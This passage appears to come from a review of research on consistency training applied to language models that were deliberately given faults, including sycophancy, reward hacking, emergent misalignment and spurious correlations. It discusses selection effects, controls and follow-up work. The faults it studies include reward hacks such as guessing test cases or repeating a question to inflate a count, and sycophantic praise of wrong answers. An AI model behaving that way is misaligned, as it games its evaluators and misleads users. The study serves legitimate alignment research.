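| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | +6.0 |
| Control: plain greedy answers | −7.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Control: external reward model picks | −6.2 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

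Most of these averages are smaller than the variation between runs. For example, diverse decoding's effect on reward hacking had a standard deviation of 28.6 points. Africa and Mani therefore rely mainly on how often a fault decreased rather than on the size of the decrease.

They also measured how readily the models complied with harmful requests. The average score, where higher is worse, rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 afterwards, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs. A method can therefore reduce the fault researchers are watching and still make the model less safe in another way.

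### When picking the best response makes a fault worse

Several methods generate multiple responses and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani proved a simple condition for when this selection makes a fault more common. Let $S$ be a response's score, and let $M$ be 1 if the response is misaligned and 0 otherwise. The function

$$\eta(s) = \Pr(M = 1 \mid S = s)$$

is the share of responses with score $s$ that are misaligned. If η never falls as the score rises, picking the best of $k$ independent responses gives a misalignment rate at least as high as picking one at random, and a larger $k$ never lowers it. If η never rises with the score, the opposite holds. The reason is that the highest of $k$ scores tends to be higher than a single score, and the rate after selection is the average of η at that highest score.

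Suppose half of a model's responses score high and half score low, and that 60% of the high-scoring ones and 40% of the low-scoring ones are misaligned. A random response is misaligned 50% of the time. The best of two is a high-scoring response unless both score low, which happens a quarter of the time, so its misalignment rate is

$$0.75 \times 60\% + 0.25 \times 40\% = 55\%.$$

With four responses, all four score low one time in 16, so the rate is 58.75%. It cannot exceed 60%, however many responses the method samples. If the low-scoring responses were the worse ones, the same selection would lower the rate to 45% with two responses and 41.25% with four.

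A developer could use this as a test before training by scoring a sample of responses and checking whether the high-scoring ones are worse. Africa and Mani did this by sorting responses into ten groups by score. In most cases, the misalignment rate varied by less than 10 percentage points across groups. For reward hacking in the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama, scored with diverse decoding, the rate ranged from 47% to 56%. Selection cannot move the rate outside that range, so it could account for a change of 9 points at most. Diverse decoding lowered reward hacking by 27.7 points on average in the smaller models, and by 61.3 points in Llama-3.1-8B.

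Africa and Mani describe one curve as clearly sloped, the one for reward hacking in the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama. They interpret the slope as a sign that selection increases reward hacking. But they also report that the top-scoring responses were the least misaligned, which by their own proposition predicts a decrease. Reward hacking in this model did fall, by an average of 14.9 points.

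Varying the number of candidates also gave little evidence that selection was the cause. On Llama-3.1-8B, training on a single response with no selection reduced reward hacking by 17.1 points with self-confidence and 14.6 with diverse decoding. With 16 candidates, both reductions were 9.8 points, and diverse decoding with two candidates increased reward hacking by 9.8. The pattern is more informative than the sizes, because the appendix gives a starting rate of 22.78% for this experiment but reports a 39-point reduction from the same rate in a related one, which is impossible if both are percentages of responses.

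### What else could explain the changes

If selection explains little, the effect may come simply from training on the model's own outputs. To test this, Africa and Mani trained models on greedy answers, which are generated by always taking the most probable next token, with no scoring, filtering or choice between candidates. This control reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as the consistency methods or more often. But it lowered average sycophancy by only 0.7 points, while four of the five consistency methods raised it by 4.2 to 7.8 points.

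Africa and Mani attribute the overall effects mainly to distribution shift, meaning that the pseudo-labels as a whole differ from what the model would normally produce, whichever candidate is selected. However, they attribute the effect on sycophancy to the scoring and selection steps.

The averages make the second conclusion look more secure than it is. Sycophancy fell in only 6 of the 20 greedy runs, or 30%, close to the 25% for the consistency methods. Of the methods that raised sycophancy, only self-confidence picks among several candidates by score. Self-refinement rewrites a single draft, and self-rewarding adds a grade to a single response. Diverse decoding also picks among candidates by score, but it lowered sycophancy slightly on average.

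Multi-view consistency gives the cleanest comparison with the greedy control, because both use greedy answers as labels and differ only in the agreement filter. In matched runs, it raised sycophancy by 7.2 points more than the control did. The filter keeps answers on which several formats agree, so it would have this effect if sycophantic answers are more stable across formats than corrections. However, the p-value was 0.042, and this was one of many comparisons.

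The control with an external reward model supports the idea that selection matters. In this control, a separately trained model of people's preferences picked the best of several candidates. In 18 of 20 runs, sycophancy did not fall, although the average increase was only 1.5 points. Developers commonly select training data this way, so the result is relevant beyond methods called consistency methods.

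The evidence for distribution shift is mostly indirect. It rests on the flat curves, the success of training without selection, and two experiments that replaced some pseudo-labels with another model's. When half of the labels came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama without the fault, the reduction in reward hacking grew from 19.5 to 39.0 points. When half came from the stronger 70-billion-parameter model, it shrank from 24.9 to 2.4. The source of the labels mattered, and a stronger source was not better. But the starting results, with no labels replaced, differed by 5.4 points between the two experiments, even though the condition should have been the same. A direct test would measure how far each method's labels depart from the model's usual outputs and check whether larger departures produce larger changes in behaviour.

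### Brittle and coherent errors

Africa and Mani propose that the effect of consistency training depends on the structure of the error. The training tends to remove brittle errors, because they change or disappear when the prompt or the sampling changes, and to strengthen coherent errors, because they stay the same.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 60% of its responses to a prompt and behaves well in the other 40%, and the good responses are all the same. If the bad responses are also all the same, the most common response is bad, and training on it would strengthen the fault. If the bad responses are divided equally among six different tricks, each trick has only 10%, so the good response is the most common and training on it would weaken the fault. The result of a majority vote depends in the same way on whether wrong answers are shared or scattered.

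If confirmation bias meant that training on its own outputs made a model do more of whatever it already did most, reward hacking should have increased, since its average rate was 76.1%, almost the same as for sycophancy. It usually fell, so the overall frequency of a fault is not enough to predict what self-training does to it. Confirmation bias could still act on particular responses by making a model more confident in whichever one is most probable. The experiments cannot confirm this, because they measured how often models misbehaved, not how confident they were. Greedy answers roughly approximate the most probable response, so this account predicts that training on them would raise sycophancy, but it did not clearly do so.

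Africa and Mani have some evidence that sycophancy and reward hacking differ in structure. They compared the labels that the 8- and 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llamas produced for the same prompts, and the divergence was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic responses followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while reward hacks ranged from repeating a question to raise a count to guessing the test cases. However, the comparison is between two models, while the theory concerns one model given different versions of a prompt. Some of the difference may also come from the prompts, since the sycophancy prompts all concern the same kind of arithmetic and the reward hacking tasks are varied.

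The results for the largest models make the distinction between brittle and coherent errors harder to use. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking increased in all ten runs, by an average of 23.0 points, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten and spurious correlations fell in nine. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models exploit scoring rules more coherently, which would turn a brittle error into a coherent one. This is plausible, but they did not measure coherence before training and use it to predict the outcome. Without such a measurement, an error could end up being called coherent only because it grew.

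### Why BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy in other experiments

BCT and ACT increased sycophancy in the model organisms, although both methods had made ordinary models less sycophantic in earlier results. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models behaved before training. Irpan and colleagues used models whose responses to clean prompts were usually not sycophantic, so training extended that good behaviour to the wrapped prompts. The model organisms often responded sycophantically even to clean prompts, so training extended the sycophancy instead.

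An experiment by Gautam and colleagues supports the general principle. They trained three models on harmful examples under a system prompt that described the bad behaviour, a technique called inoculation prompting. The models then behaved well without the prompt but became misaligned again when it was restored. They then used BCT to teach each model to respond with the prompt as it did without it, and misalignment fell to near zero. These models were also deliberately made faulty, but their responses without the prompt were good.

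The explanation fits the sycophancy organisms less well. In the paper's example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the wrapped prompt adds a user's wrong answer. The clean prompt contains no opinion for the model to agree with, so the model's response to it can be right or wrong but not sycophantic in the same sense.

Differences in the training procedure may also matter. According to the appendix, both methods match the two prompts over a shared ending, and their targets appear to come from the model as it trains. The original versions took their targets from the initial model, and the original BCT trained on complete responses. Taking targets from a changing model removes one of the safeguards against collapse, which might help explain the low MMLU scores. The two prompts in the arithmetic example also share very little wording, so ACT has few meaningful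 positions to compare.

The earlier work also differed in using instruction-tuned models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the five label-producing methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version and lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Reward hacking fell by similar amounts, 16.0 points in the base version and 14.9 in the instruction-tuned one. Africa and Mani conclude that instruction tuning strongly protects against the increase in sycophancy, and they recommend dealing with sycophancy before applying consistency training.

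The comparison covers only one pair of models and does not include BCT or ACT. The paper reports starting rates only as averages across models. Sycophancy started at 77.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 28.5 points, so some models must have been close to 100% and had little room to get worse.

### How far the results reach

All four faults are artificial. About 20 arithmetic examples produced the sycophancy. It may be more uniform than the kind that develops during ordinary training, which should make it easier to entrench. The 70-billion-parameter results come from a single seed. Africa and Mani did not test deliberate deception, which they expect to be a coherent fault.

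Language models also judged many of the responses. For emergent misalignment, GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 100 for alignment, and scores below 30 counted as misaligned. Africa and Mani varied this cut-off between 20 and 40 and found that misalignment still fell in at least 96% of 75 runs, so the direction of the effect does not depend on the exact cut-off. But at the original cut-off, misalignment fell in 97% of runs in this check, compared with 61% in the main results for the same methods and model sizes. Africa and Mani do not explain the gap.

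No independent group seems to have repeated the experiments on model organisms. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where both authors work, lists a related open research problem: whether such methods can train away misalignment that is present from the start, and how to identify in advance the methods that would cause it.

In the closest follow-up, *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small, ordinary instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the same 1,213 questions with four methods: BCT, ACT, attention consistency training and a reinforcement learning method that matches how often a model gives the suggested answer with and without the suggestion. All four made the models less likely to follow a wrong suggestion of the kind used in training, so the increase in sycophancy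 did not recur.

The same training also made the models less likely to follow correct suggestions. Gupta and colleagues took questions that the models answered wrongly without a suggestion, and added a suggestion of either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion on more than half of these questions. Training reduced both rates by nearly the same amount, with differences between −2 and +7 percentage points. The trained models therefore kept more of the errors they made on clean prompts, even when the suggestion was correct.

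Gupta and colleagues also trained both models on their own answers to prompts without suggestions. This made Llama more likely to follow suggestions, but for the suggestion used in BCT training, it reduced Gemma's tendency to do so by about two thirds as much as BCT did. Self-training without a selection step can therefore make a model more or less likely to follow suggestions. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions also made every model, including the originals, more likely to follow suggestions, so an increase after further training does not necessarily come from consistency or from a model's own labels.

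Finally, they tried to make BCT distinguish good suggestions from bad ones by using the true answers. This version kept a target if it was right, corrected it if the suggestion was right and the target wrong, and dropped the remaining examples. On Gemma, it left the models more willing to follow correct suggestions than ordinary BCT did, but also more willing to follow wrong ones. Correct suggestions still lost 1.06 times as much influence as wrong ones, compared with 1.26 times under ordinary BCT.
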